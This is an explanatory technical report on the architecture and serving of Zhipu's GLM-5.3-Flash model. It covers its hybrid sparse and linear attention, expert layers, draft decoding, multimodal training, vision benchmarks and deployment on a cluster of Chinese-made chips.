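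Selecting in groups may also reduce the number of separate places the layer can read. The Qwen model selects 512 groups of four, or 2,048 tokens in total. According to gmagazine, GLM-5.3-Flash has the same token limit. If it also fills that limit with whole groups, it can read from at most 512 places at once. That is plenty for a question about one clause in a contract, but it could be too few for adding up 3,000 payments scattered through a ledger. An agent would probably write a short program for that, though.

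### Zhipu's efficiency figures

In *GLM-5.3-Flash*, Zhipu reports that the new model needs 3.01 times less attention compute and a KV cache 4.44 times smaller than GLM-5.3. These savings are in addition to those from sparse attention, which GLM-5.3 already uses.

Zhipu's figures both remove the effect of model size. The compute figure is per head and per layer, and the cache figure is an average per layer, with every number stored in BF16, a 16-bit format. This is a fair way to compare designs, but the cost of hardware depends on the compute and cache of the whole model.

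Most of the cache saving comes from having fewer layers with a cache. All 78 layers of GLM-5.3 store something for each token, while only 11 of GLM-5.3-Flash's 45 do. That alone lowers the average cache per layer by a factor of 45/11, or about 4.1. Dropping the 64 position numbers probably accounts for much of the rest. Kimi K3 saves cache the same way. SGLang's developers calculate that Kimi K3's cache would take 105 kilobytes per token if all 93 layers used MLA, but it takes 27 because only 24 of them do.

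GLM-5.3-Flash also has fewer layers overall, and the per-layer figures leave this out. For the whole model, the cache shrinks by

*4.44 × 78/45 ≈ 7.7*

The 90 gigabytes that GLM-5.3 needs for a million tokens fall to about 12, with both figures excluding the indexer's much smaller keys. The same correction raises the compute saving from 3.01 to about 5.2, provided the two models have the same number of heads. They seem to, since the site ApXML lists 64 heads for GLM-5.3-Flash, the same number as in GLM-5.3.

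Zhipu also compared the model with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. GLM-5.3-Flash had the lowest attention compute of the group, but its cache was slightly larger than either rival's, and Zhipu concedes there is room for improvement. This comparison, too, depends on whether the cache is counted per layer or for the whole model. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so if its cache is only slightly smaller per layer, its total cache must be about twice as large as GLM-5.3-Flash's.

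A smaller cache lets Zhipu fit more users on each chip, and the chips in its cluster are short of memory.

Outsiders can check most of this because the published files list the layer counts and vector sizes, from which they can calculate the cache size by multiplication. The speed users get is harder to predict because it also depends on the chips and software.

### The claim to be the first

Zhipu calls GLM-5.3-Flash the first open-source "frontier" model to combine sparse and linear attention. The claim would be false without the word "frontier", because the MiniCPM team released MiniCPM-SALA, which also combines them, half a year earlier, in February 2026. That model has the same three-to-one mix, open weights and support for up to a million tokens, though it uses different versions of both kinds of attention. It has only 9 billion parameters and is not a frontier model. The MiniCPM-SALA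 paper cites several earlier papers that had begun to explore the combination.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, is larger than GLM-5.3-Flash, has open weights and uses KDA, but its other layers attend to the whole text, so it doesn't combine KDA with sparse attention.

The closest competitor is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model in the Qwen team's paper. It has 125 billion parameters, three linear layers for every sparse one and an indexer that works on groups of four tokens. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), Alibaba released it on 26 August, the same day as GLM-5.3-Flash. The technology site DoNews carried Zhipu's announcement of *GLM-5.3-Flash* at 22:21 that day, so Alibaba may well have been a few hours ahead. The order matters little, because the Qwen model is smaller and only a preview of the next generation, and Zhipu's model had already been in public use as Ox Alpha for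 six days. The two companies had clearly been working on the same idea for months.

Moonshot has since adopted essentially the same combination as Zhipu in a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the main change was to replace the 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention while keeping all 69 KDA layers.

### Accuracy on long texts

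Zhipu says the design keeps the model precise over long contexts. Its documentation cites the compute and cache figures in support but gives no accuracy score for long texts. The best available evidence comes from tests of similar models.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is the most useful of these because the design is so similar. The Qwen team compared two versions of it, one with full attention in every fourth layer and one with sparse attention there. One of their tests was MRCR, which hides several similar passages in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce a particular one. With eight such passages, the scores were:

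| Length in tokens | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 97.14 | 95.98 |
| 256,000 | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| 512,000 | 30.66 | 40.53 |
| 1 million | 20.71 | 26.44 |

Selecting tokens lowered scores by about one point at the shorter lengths and raised them at the longer ones, perhaps because the model attended to less irrelevant text. So selection, including the averaging of keys, seems to do little harm.

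The drop between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens is much more striking. At a million tokens, the sparse version scored only 26, although it can accept a text that long. On RULER, a set of mostly simpler retrieval tasks, the same version scored 93 beyond 512,000 tokens. A model that is good at finding one planted fact in a very long text can still be poor at telling eight similar passages apart.

GLM-5.3-Flash may do better than these scores suggest. The Qwen team trained the sparse attention on texts of 256,000 tokens, and the scores drop just beyond that length. If Zhipu trained on longer texts, its model could keep performing well at greater lengths.

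Results from the smaller models are mixed. In its makers' comparison, Kimi Linear had the best RULER score at 128,000 tokens, 84.3, ahead of an otherwise similar model with full attention. MiniCPM-SALA scored 89.4 on RULER at that length, compared with 71.7 for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of about the same size, but it scored lower than Qwen3-8B on the eight-passage version of MRCR, 10.1 to 12.2. The MiniCPM comparison is weaker evidence about the design than the Kimi Linear one because the two models had different training data.

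MiniMax, another Chinese company, however, tested linear layers at scale while developing its M2 model and found that they severely hurt multi-hop reasoning, especially beyond 32,000 tokens, according to gmagazine. A multi-hop question needs several facts in sequence, such as which supplier made a faulty part and who signed that supplier's contract. MiniMax used full attention throughout M2, and its next model, M3, has sparse attention but no linear layers. Other adopters have less reason to worry because Moonshot's and Alibaba's mixes both beat full attention in the companies' own tests, but neither of the results above measures multi-hop reasoning.

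Because the weights are open, outsiders can measure part of the loss in accuracy. They could raise the limit of 2,048 tokens until the sparse layers read the entire text, then run the same questions again. If the answers improve, the selection was leaving out useful tokens. The linear layers are harder to test because replacing them with full attention would require retraining the model.

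## Experts, training data, and image and video input

About 95% of GLM-5.3-Flash's parameters are in its experts. Baidu's cloud page for the model, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists 288 experts per layer, and each token uses eight of them. The specification site ApXML also lists one shared expert, which every token passes through, and three ordinary layers with no router, which leaves 42 layers with experts.

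A token travels through the model as a list of 4,096 numbers. The router holds another list of the same length for every expert, and it multiplies the two lists to get that expert's score. The layer then runs the eight experts with the highest scores and adds up their results:

*output = E₀(x) + Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)*

Here *x* is the token's list, *E₀* is the shared expert, and the sum covers the eight chosen experts *Eᵢ* with weights *gᵢ* based on their scores. If a layer had only four experts, with scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, a router that picks two would run the first and third, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

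The router and the experts learn together, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts. An expert that starts out slightly better can get more tokens, learn more from them and attract still more. To prevent this in GLM-4.5, Zhipu added a correction to each expert's score that falls when the expert is overloaded and rises when it is idle. Raschka describes the new model's expert layers as a scaled-down version of GLM-5.2's, so Zhipu probably still does something similar.

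ApXML's figures are enough to work out where the parameters are. An expert consists of three tables of 4,096 × 2,048 numbers, or about 25.2 million parameters, so

*42 layers × 288 experts × 25.2 million ≈ 304 billion*

Each token uses nine experts per layer, including the shared one, which comes to about 9.5 billion parameters. The other 8.5 billion active parameters are mostly in attention, the three ordinary layers and the vocabulary tables. Every token uses these too, so 5.6% of the model's parameters are active, although the router picks only 2.8% of the experts.

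| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 355B | 32B | 9.0% | 92 |
| GLM-5.3 | 744B | 40B | 5.4% | 78 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320B | 18B | 5.6% | 45 |

GLM-5.3-Flash is cheaper to run than GLM-5.3 because it is a smaller model, though it is no sparser. It is also cheaper to run than GLM-4.5, which is about the same size, because it uses a smaller share of its parameters.

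### What the smaller active size saves

Each token takes about 36 billion operations, at two per active parameter, compared with 64 billion in GLM-4.5 and 80 billion in GLM-5.3. Having fewer layers also reduces waiting, though it doesn't reduce the arithmetic further, because the active parameters already include those of every layer. Each layer needs the previous layer's result, and when several chips share a layer, they have to exchange partial results before the next layer can start. With 45 layers, these exchanges happen about half as often as with 92.

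None of this reduces the memory the model needs, because the router might pick any expert for the next token. Slower memory is adequate for a single user, though. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face ran the model on two small graphics cards, with experts stored in the computer's ordinary memory, and got 18.3 tokens a second. With 16 or more simultaneous requests, the total levelled off at about 64 tokens a second.

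The total size also matters for speed once a service is busy. One user's token needs eight experts per layer, but a hundred users' tokens need many different ones. If the router spreads its choices evenly, the chance that none of the hundred tokens needs a particular expert is

*(1 − 8/288)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.06*

The chips therefore have to read about 94% of the experts at each step, not 3%. But they read each expert only once for all the tokens that need it, so the amount they read per user still falls as more users share a step.

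### Four residual streams instead of one

In an ordinary model, a layer adds its result to the token's list of numbers instead of replacing the list:

*xₙₑₓₜ = x + F(x)*

*F* is what the layer computes. Engineers call the running list the **residual stream**. It gives information from early layers a direct path to the last one, but every layer has to add to the same 4,096 numbers, and later additions can obscure earlier ones.

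GLM-5.3-Flash keeps four streams per token. The method is called **Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections** (mHC) and comes from DeepSeek. Each update has the form

*Xₙₑₓₜ = AX + bF(cX)*

- *X* holds the four streams, one per row.
- *c* contains the weights with which the layer combines the four streams into one list before it runs.
- *b* determines how much of the layer's result goes into each stream.
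- *A* is a 4 × 4 matrix that mixes the streams with one another.

The layer still runs once, on a single list, so the four streams add little arithmetic. But the chips have to move four lists through memory instead of one.

The mixing is the risky part. Take two streams that hold the numbers 10 and 2, and this mixing matrix:

| | From stream 1 | From stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New stream 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
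| New stream 2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The new values are 10.4 and 4. Their total has grown from 12 to 14.4, a factor of 1.2. After 45 such steps, the total would be about 3,700 times its starting value. If the rows and columns added up to 0.8 instead, it would shrink to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value. Either change would make a deep model very hard to train.

mHC allows only matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1, such as this one:

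| | From stream 1 | From stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New stream 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New stream 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The streams become 8.4 and 3.6, which still add up to 12. Each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones because the rows sum to 1, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The columns also sum to 1, so the step passes on all of each old stream. Multiplying two matrices of this kind gives another of the same kind, so both properties hold at any depth. The layers' own results can still make the streams grow.

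To get such a matrix, the model starts from positive numbers and repeatedly rescales the rows, then the columns, to sum to 1. Starting from rows of (3, 1) and (1, 1), this converges to about (0.63, 0.37) and (0.37, 0.63). DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds, so the result is approximate. In its experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, unconstrained mixing amplified signals by up to about 3,000 times, compared with around 1.6 times for the constrained version.

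Zhipu credits mHC with better "scaling efficiency", meaning more ability for the same amount of computing. But Zhipu doesn't compare GLM-5.3-Flash with a single-stream version, so it isn't clear how much mHC contributes.

### The draft layer

The published files also contain one extra layer that drafts tokens ahead of the main model. The main model can check several drafted tokens together in little more time than it takes to generate one, because the chip spends most of each decode step fetching parameters, leaving arithmetic capacity unused.

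Suppose the answer so far is "The capital of Australia" and the draft layer proposes "is", "Sydney" and a comma. The main model processes all three in one pass and predicts its own token at each position. Its predictions match "is" but have "Canberra" in place of "Sydney", so the software keeps "is", writes "Canberra" and discards the comma. The pass has produced two tokens instead of the usual one. If all three draft tokens had matched, it would have produced four, because the main model also predicts the token after the last draft.

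If each draft is right with probability *p*, provided the ones before it were right, then *k* drafts yield on average

*1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ*

tokens per pass. With *p* = 0.8, three drafts give 2.95 tokens and five give 3.69. With *p* = 0.5, the figures are 1.88 and 1.97, so the two additional drafts are hardly worth the trouble. vLLM's sample commands use three or five.

Drafting also takes time. In vLLM's timings for a single user on four Nvidia chips, the median wait between one piece of output and the next rose from 5.15 to 6.64 milliseconds with three drafts. To break even, a pass must produce only about 1.3 tokens on average.

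The answers should be equally good with or without drafts, since the main model checks every token. In vLLM's results on a set of school maths problems, the model scored 91.4% without drafts and 91.2% with them.

### The training corpus and the base model

The 30-trillion-token corpus contains text, images and video, and is slightly larger than GLM-5's 28.5 trillion tokens. Little else about it is public. Nvidia's catalogue entry, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, but marks the amounts of image and video data and Zhipu's collection and labelling methods as undisclosed.

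The figures do allow a rough estimate of the training cost. A common rule is six operations per active parameter for each training token, three times as many as for inference, because training also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives

*6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations*

The same calculation for GLM-5 gives 6.8 × 10²⁴, so the new base model probably took about half as much computing, despite its larger corpus. The estimate assumes that Zhipu trained on each corpus once, and it excludes attention, post-training and any failed runs.

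Zhipu tested the new base model against GLM-4.5-Base, GLM-5-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. On its documentation page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the company concludes that the new model is better overall than GLM-4.5-Base and "competitive" with GLM-5-Base on most of the tests, but it draws no conclusion about DeepSeek's model.

"Competitive" usually means close behind, which would still be a good result for a model with 43% of GLM-5's parameters. The win over GLM-4.5-Base is less impressive because that model is 13 months older and Zhipu has had time to improve its training data. The comparison with GLM-5 also suggests that post-training contributed a lot to the finished model's performance. Zhipu reports that the finished model beats GLM-5.2, which is about as large as GLM-5 and came out four months after it, yet the new base model has no clear lead even over GLM-5's base model.

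### What "natively multimodal" means

A language model works on lists of numbers, so the first job is to turn a picture into such lists. A separate network, the **vision encoder**, does this in GLM-5.3-Flash:

1. The software puts a row of placeholder tokens where the image belongs in the prompt, with markers for the start and end. Video frames use the same placeholder as images.
2. The encoder divides the image into small squares and computes lists of numbers that describe them.
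3. These lists take the place of the placeholders, and the model's 45 layers process them along with the text.

From then on, attention treats image and text tokens alike. If a user writes "make the blue button larger", the model can use the part of the screenshot that shows the button when it processes the word "button".

Images use up a lot of context. If each token covered a square of 28 by 28 pixels, a screenshot of 1,120 by 840 pixels would take 40 × 30 = 1,200 tokens, about as many as 900 English words. A 48-minute video at one frame a second and 300 tokens a frame would take 864,000, most of the context window. (Both token rates are made up for the example.)

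The older and cheaper way to build a model that handles images is to add vision to a finished text model. Developers connect an existing vision encoder to the language model through a small network, then train that network on pictures with captions. They often leave the language model unchanged at first, which protects its writing and coding skills. But a caption such as "a settings page with a save button" doesn't mention that the button is six pixels too low, so this training does little to make the network pass that detail on.

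In a natively multimodal model, the training data includes images from pre-training on, so all the parameters can adapt to them. Training this way costs more, and images take up capacity that the model could otherwise use for text. Zhipu bases its claim that GLM-5.3-Flash is natively multimodal on its multimodal corpus. The launch documentation doesn't describe the encoder or specify whether images were included from the start of pre-training or added later.

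Zhipu used to make separate models for vision. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) introduced GLM-4.5V, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Zhipu built it on GLM-4.5-Air, the smaller text model of that generation, so users who wanted image input could not use the larger model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a programmer can send code and screenshots to the same model.

Zhipu lists text, images, video and files as inputs, and TechNode adds that users can interleave them in one prompt. Some hosts and programs support fewer input types. Baidu lists only text and images, and vLLM's newer request-handling software accepts only text for this model, so sending images requires the older version.

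The list does not include sound, although Zhipu advertises the model for editing interviews by what people say in them. An agent can work around this by running a separate transcription program. When 智东西 asked for the best lines from a 48-minute talk by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, the agent took 57 minutes to produce a video of 17 clips with Chinese subtitles, and it left a transcript among its working files.

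The model outputs only text, so it can't generate images directly. That text can include code, such as a program that builds a restaurant in the 3D software Blender.

### Training the model to look at its own work

Zhipu mainly uses the vision encoder for programming, because many faults in a web page or game only show up when someone runs it. For example, every line of code for a booking page can be correct while a banner covers the "confirm" button.

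Zhipu generated training examples in which the model has to act in some environment, look at the result and improve it. For web pages it also used reinforcement learning, and it had agents check the pages by following the steps a real user would take. For the booking page, a training attempt might run like this:

1. The model writes the page, a browser renders it, and the model receives a screenshot.
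2. The model notices that the banner covers the button, moves it and asks for a new screenshot.
3. A checking agent opens the page as a customer would. It picks Friday, enters two guests and clicks "confirm".
4. No confirmation appears, because the button isn't connected to anything. The attempt gets a low score, even though the page now looks right.
5. Another attempt gets the customer all the way to a confirmed booking. It scores well, and training makes that kind of behaviour more likely.

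A screenshot wouldn't have shown that the button was dead, and someone testing only the code could easily have missed the banner. Zhipu hasn't published how it scores attempts, so the scoring in steps 4 and 5 is a guess based on how reinforcement learning usually works. It also hasn't published how many examples it generated.

The finished model works this way. 智东西 asked it to build a website for ZCode, Zhipu's coding tool, in the style of another product's site. The agent fetched the original, worked out its design rules and wrote the new page in about 35 minutes. It then checked screenshots of the page section by section, found a glowing ball covering the slogan, and fixed the problem. In a diving game, it took screenshots during play to check how the fish reacted to the diver and how fast the oxygen ran out.

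In a third task, the model built a playable 2D version of the mobile game *Honor of Kings* from a video of a match, but attacks and damage didn't work correctly. 智东西 blamed its own short prompt. These are single attempts that a journalist picked, so they show that the loop can work but not how often it does.

### Vision scores

In this loop, the model can fix only the problems it can see. Eden AI's *GLM-5.3-Flash Benchmark vs Gemini, DeepSeek & GPT-5.6* collects the vision scores that Zhipu published at launch. The table also includes competing models such as GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced OpenAI model, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

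| Test | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Vision-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv (charts in scientific papers, with tools) | 89.4 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 80.4 |
| Chartography (charts, with tools) | 78.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 75.0 | 64.3 |
| BabyVision (basic visual skills) | 53.4 | 70.9 | 61.6 | 46.8 | 35.1 |
| MVBench (short videos) | 77.8 | 82.2 | 75.0 | 67.1 | 69.4 |
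| MMVU (specialist videos) | 80.5 | 82.3 | 75.8 | 67.4 | 72.7 |

On a sixth test, the office-document benchmark OfficeQA Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 62.4, ahead of the only two rivals with a score (57.9 and 48.9). GLM-5.2 has no vision scores because it can't take images, according to the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR.

The model does best on charts and documents. It could use tools on both chart tests, for example to enlarge part of an image or calculate with the numbers it had read, so those scores partly reflect its skill as an agent. BabyVision depends more on perception, with puzzles that need little language or knowledge. GLM-5.3-Flash scores 17.5 points below Gemini on that test, and it also trails Gemini on both video tests, but only by a few points.

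Zhipu chose these tests. Roboflow, a company that makes computer-vision tools, runs its own tests on real-world images, and GLM-5.3-Flash did much worse on them. In Roboflow's ranking of 19 November, it scored 55.8% overall and came 54th of 73 models, while the leader, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 91.0%. GLM-5.3-Flash was weakest at object detection, which means marking where each object is in a picture. It scored 33.1% on that task and came 65th.

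Some of that gap exists because the November ranking includes models that came out after GLM-5.3-Flash. But Zhipu's own GLM-5V-Turbo, from April, scored 56.5% on object detection, according to Roboflow's *GLM 5.3 Flash vs GLM 5V Turbo*. The newer model was ahead on three of the five tasks but seems to be worse at locating things, perhaps because Zhipu trained it mostly on interfaces and documents. An agent that clicks on buttons also needs accurate positions, though a labelled button on a clean screenshot is easier to find than every object in a cluttered photograph.

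## Serving the model on Chinese-made chips

Published figures differ on the size of the cluster that runs GLM-5.3-Flash. Zhipu's English documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, gives "tens of thousands" of Chinese accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The Chinese launch text, which Zhipu posted on its official social media account, gives no number, at least in DoNews's copy, *GLM-5.3-Flash*. 晚点LatePost reported more than 100,000 a few hours after that post.

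Zhipu has since confirmed the larger number. On 27 August, 吕 (2026) reported in *10万张国产卡撑起智谱新模型线上流量* that the company had officially confirmed that 100,000 Chinese chips carried all of the model's online traffic. Zhipu repeated the claim four days later with its half-year results, describing a cluster on the scale of 100,000 chips, according to 李 (2026) in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. The results announcement is the best evidence for the number, because a listed company risks more by misleading investors than by exaggerating in a launch post.

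The two figures may not conflict, since "on the scale of 100,000" and "tens of thousands" could both describe 80,000 chips. Some press accounts, including *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos*, attribute the larger figure to Zhipu's technical documentation, but the English page has only the smaller one.

The total also depends on whether one counts packages or dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two processor dies in one package, so counting dies would double the total. On the earnings call, Zhipu's board secretary Xiao Lei said that adding up cards doesn't measure supply, and that the company looks at "effective" computing power, meaning chips that it has installed, can schedule reliably and can keep running. 东方财富网's *期内亏损收窄 智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (2026) also reports Xiao as saying that the computing power comes from Zhipu's own clusters, rented machines and purchased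 services.

Zhipu probably doesn't own most of the 100,000 chips. Its cost of sales rose from 95 million to 702 million yuan in a year, mainly because of fees for computing services. It is also building a one-gigawatt data centre, but All About Industries (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that "at least 10,000" Chinese chips are already installed there. At about 600 watts each, 100,000 chips would draw 60 megawatts, or 6% of the site's planned capacity, not counting cooling and other equipment.

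### The possible suppliers

LatePost named Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon as possible suppliers. Zhipu declined to comment, and neither its documentation nor the reports of its earnings call identify a chip model.

In *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*, the software engineer Alderson assumes that the chips are Huawei's because no other Chinese maker seems able to supply so many. That is a reasonable guess about most of the cluster, though other makers may have supplied smaller batches. *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a market note on the site CFi.CN, lists Hygon and Cambricon as direct beneficiaries of the model's success, but the note is about future orders and doesn't show that either company supplied this cluster.

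### Export controls, shortages and the earlier work on GLM-5

The United States prohibits the sale of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips to China and restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked next to the processor in an AI chip. Zhipu is also on the US Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell it even products that other Chinese firms can buy freely.

Zhipu also lacked enough chips to meet demand. On 16 February, five days after launching GLM-5, it began looking for partners among chipmakers, computing providers and companies that run models for others. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026) reports that Zhipu's clusters of Chinese chips were not growing fast enough. In its annual results, filed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas (2026), Zhipu describes a shortage since February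 and promises more work on "Day 0" adaptation, which means having a new model ready to run on Chinese chips on its release day.

By then the company had some practice. The blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Inside GLM-5*, summarizes the technical report on GLM-5, which describes versions for seven Chinese chip families: Huawei's Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. The most detailed account concerns the Atlas 800T A3, a Huawei server. Zhipu made three kinds of changes for it:

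- It stored the experts' parameters in 4 bits and most of the others in 8. At 8 bits throughout, GLM-5 would fill 744 gigabytes. With the experts at 4 bits it needs little more than half of that.
- It wrote fused kernels. A **kernel** is a small program that performs one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A fused kernel performs several operations in a row, so the intermediate results don't have to travel to memory and back.
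- It changed the scheduling so that the chips spent less time waiting for instructions, and it reused the stored cache when requests began with the same text.

According to the blog, a single Chinese server then matched a foreign "double-card" cluster and halved the cost of serving long texts. The blog doesn't name the foreign cards. AI servers commonly hold eight or more chips, so if the comparison is with two cards, each Chinese chip was much slower than each foreign one. In that case, the saving must have come from the price of the hardware.

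### Why memory is the limit

The 320 billion parameters of GLM-5.3-Flash take up 320 gigabytes at 8 bits each, not counting the memory needed to process input. Alderson gives the following figures for a Huawei chip and a current Nvidia one, but warns that reliable numbers for Chinese hardware are hard to find.

| | Huawei Ascend 910C | Nvidia Rubin VR200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 288 GB or more |
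| Memory speed | about 3 TB per second | 22 TB per second |
| Peak arithmetic, in operations per second | 1.6 quadrillion (8-bit) | 35 quadrillion (4-bit) |
| Power | about 600 W | about 2,000 W |

The model needs at least four of the Huawei chips. Suppose Zhipu uses a server with eight, which have 768 gigabytes between them. The parameters take 320 and leave 448 for everything else. A user who fills the million-token window needs about 12 gigabytes of KV cache at 16 bits per number, so the server can hold about 37 such users. Precision makes a large difference here:

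| Full-window users per server of eight chips | 96 GB chips | 288 GB chips |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and cache at 16 bits | 10 | 138 |
| Parameters at 8 bits, cache at 16 | 37 | 165 |
| Parameters and cache at 8 bits | 74 | 330 |

(The table excludes working memory and any duplicate copies of the cache that the chips might keep.) Few requests are that long. Requests to Ox Alpha on OpenRouter average 68,000 tokens. At that length, a user's cache takes only about 0.8 gigabytes, and the same server could hold around 550 users with a 16-bit cache.

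Memory speed is the other constraint, and it matters most during decode. When a hundred users are waiting for their next token, the server has to read nearly all of the parameters at each step. Eight Huawei chips read 24 terabytes a second together, so this takes

*320 GB ÷ 24 TB/s ≈ 13 milliseconds*

A hundred tokens require 3.6 trillion arithmetic operations, which the same chips could finish in about 0.3 milliseconds at their peak rate. Even at a third of that rate, their arithmetic units would be idle more than 90% of the time.

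So on chips like these, extra arithmetic is worth doing if it avoids a memory access. Zhipu calls this trading compute for bandwidth. The company also uses more communication between chips to save memory.

### The serving engine

An inference engine collects users' requests, groups them into batches, tracks their caches and starts the kernels. Zhipu built its own on top of the open-source engine SGLang because neither the chips nor the model was standard. Most existing kernels use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and any code Zhipu had written for GLM-5 didn't cover the linear attention layers.

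**W8A8 quantization** stores the weights (W) in 8 bits and also rounds the activations (A), the numbers the model computes along the way, to 8 bits. Take the weights 0.7312 and −0.4187 and the activations 2.08 and 5.03. With a scale of 0.01 for the weights and 0.1 for the activations, the chip stores the whole numbers 73, −42, 21 and 50. It multiplies and adds these:

*73 × 21 − 42 × 50 = −567*

Multiplying by both scales gives −0.567. The exact result is −0.585, so the rounding error is about 3%. In a sum over thousands of numbers, many of the errors cancel.

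Outliers are more of a problem. If one activation in the group is 254, the scale has to rise to 2 to fit it into 8 bits, and a value of 0.8 then rounds to zero. For GLM-5 on the Huawei server, Zhipu used QuaRot, a method that rotates the lists of numbers before rounding them, which spreads one large value over many positions. The reverse rotation is built into the model's other tables, so the result stays the same apart from rounding. Zhipu hasn't said whether it does this for GLM-5.3-Flash, or how much accuracy the model loses to quantization.

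The **cache** uses three formats: INT8 (8-bit whole numbers), FP8 (8-bit floating-point numbers) and BF16 (16-bit floating-point numbers). Zhipu doesn't specify which parts of the cache use which format. A sensible split would keep the running state of the linear layers in BF16, because the model updates that state at every token and rounding errors could build up. The sparse layers write each token's entry once and never change it, so rounding to 8 bits should do less harm there.

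The use of FP8 doesn't rule out the 910C. Alderson reports that the chip has no built-in FP8 arithmetic, but an engine can store numbers in FP8 and convert them before it calculates.

**Tensor parallelism** divides a single operation among several chips. Zhipu applies it to the linear attention layers and the LM head, the last step of the model, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the LM head is a table of 4,096 × 150,000 numbers, or about 614 megabytes at 8 bits. If eight chips each score an eighth of the vocabulary, each reads only 77 megabytes, and the chips then compare their highest-scoring tokens. In the linear layers, each chip can compute some of the heads and store the state for only those. The chips must exchange results at every layer, so Zhipu keeps each group within one server, where the connections are fastest.

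Zhipu's documentation names two further techniques, **ReplaySSM** and **Layer Split**, without explaining them. Their names and the model's design suggest what they do.

SSM stands for state-space model, a family of designs that keep a running state much like the one in the linear layers. Such a state is awkward to rewind. Suppose the draft layer proposes five tokens and the main model rejects the last three. An ordinary cache just drops three entries, but the linear layers have already mixed the rejected tokens into their state. The engine could save a copy of the state after each drafted token. If the linear layers have 64 heads with 128 numbers per key and value, the state takes

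*34 layers × 64 heads × 128 × 128 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 71 megabytes*

so five copies would take more than 350 megabytes per user. The alternative is to keep one copy from before the draft, along with the keys, values and rates of the five tokens, which take less than 2 megabytes per token. The engine can then rebuild the correct state by replaying the accepted tokens. This costs a little arithmetic, which the chips have to spare during decode.

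Layer Split probably concerns the sparse layers. Their compressed cache has one list per token that all the heads share, so dividing the heads among eight chips would leave each chip with a full copy, which takes 12 gigabytes for a million tokens. If each chip instead stored the cache for one or two of the 11 layers and sent it to the others when they needed it, no chip would store more than about 2.2 gigabytes, but the chips would have to communicate more.

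### Separate pools for images, prompts and answers

Zhipu also divides the cluster into three pools of chips, one for encoding images, one for prefill and one for decode. Suppose a programmer sends a screenshot of a broken web page and 60,000 tokens of code:

1. A chip in the encoding pool turns the screenshot into lists of numbers.
2. A group of chips in the prefill pool processes the code and the screenshot together and fills the KV cache.
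3. The cluster's network copies the cache and the state of the linear layers to the decode pool. For 60,000 tokens, the cache is about 0.7 gigabytes at 16 bits.
4. Chips in the decode pool write the answer, one step at a time, alongside the answers to many other users.

If the same chips processed prompts and generated answers, one long prompt could delay all the other users. A million-token prompt takes about 36 quadrillion operations, excluding attention. That keeps eight Huawei chips busy for 2.8 seconds at their peak rate, and probably several times longer in practice. An engine can process a long prompt in pieces to shorten the interruptions, but users whose answers are being generated would still notice a slowdown.

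Separate pools also let Zhipu match the number of chips in each pool to the traffic. Coding agents resend mostly the same text, which the engine has already cached, so they need relatively little prefill. A customer who uploads a thousand videos needs a lot of encoding but only very short answers.

The drawback is the copying in step 3, which moves 12 gigabytes for a full window. That takes about a quarter of a second over a 50-gigabyte-per-second connection. Zhipu says it developed its own high-bandwidth network for the cluster but hasn't published the network's speed.

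The arrangement suits the direction of Chinese chip design. Huawei's newer 950 series has two versions, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode, which differ mainly in memory speed. If Zhipu does buy from several makers, pools would also let it use each chip for the phase it handles best.

### GLM-5.3 as a kernel programmer

Zhipu's engineers had help from an agent that runs on GLM-5.3. It developed and tuned kernels, looked for bottlenecks and improved the serving software.

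Kernels are good work for an agent because a computer can check both whether they are correct and how fast they run. Zhipu hasn't described its procedure, but tuning the kernel that updates the linear layers' state might go like this:

1. The agent writes a first version and runs it on a few thousand random inputs.
2. It compares the results with those of a slow version that engineers trust. Two values are wrong at the edge of a table, and it fixes the error.
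3. It measures the time and finds that the kernel spends most of it waiting for memory.
4. It merges two steps so that the intermediate result stays on the chip, then tests and times the kernel again.

The agent can repeat steps 2 to 4 overnight. An engineer still has to decide which kernels matter and whether the tests cover the cases that occur in real traffic.

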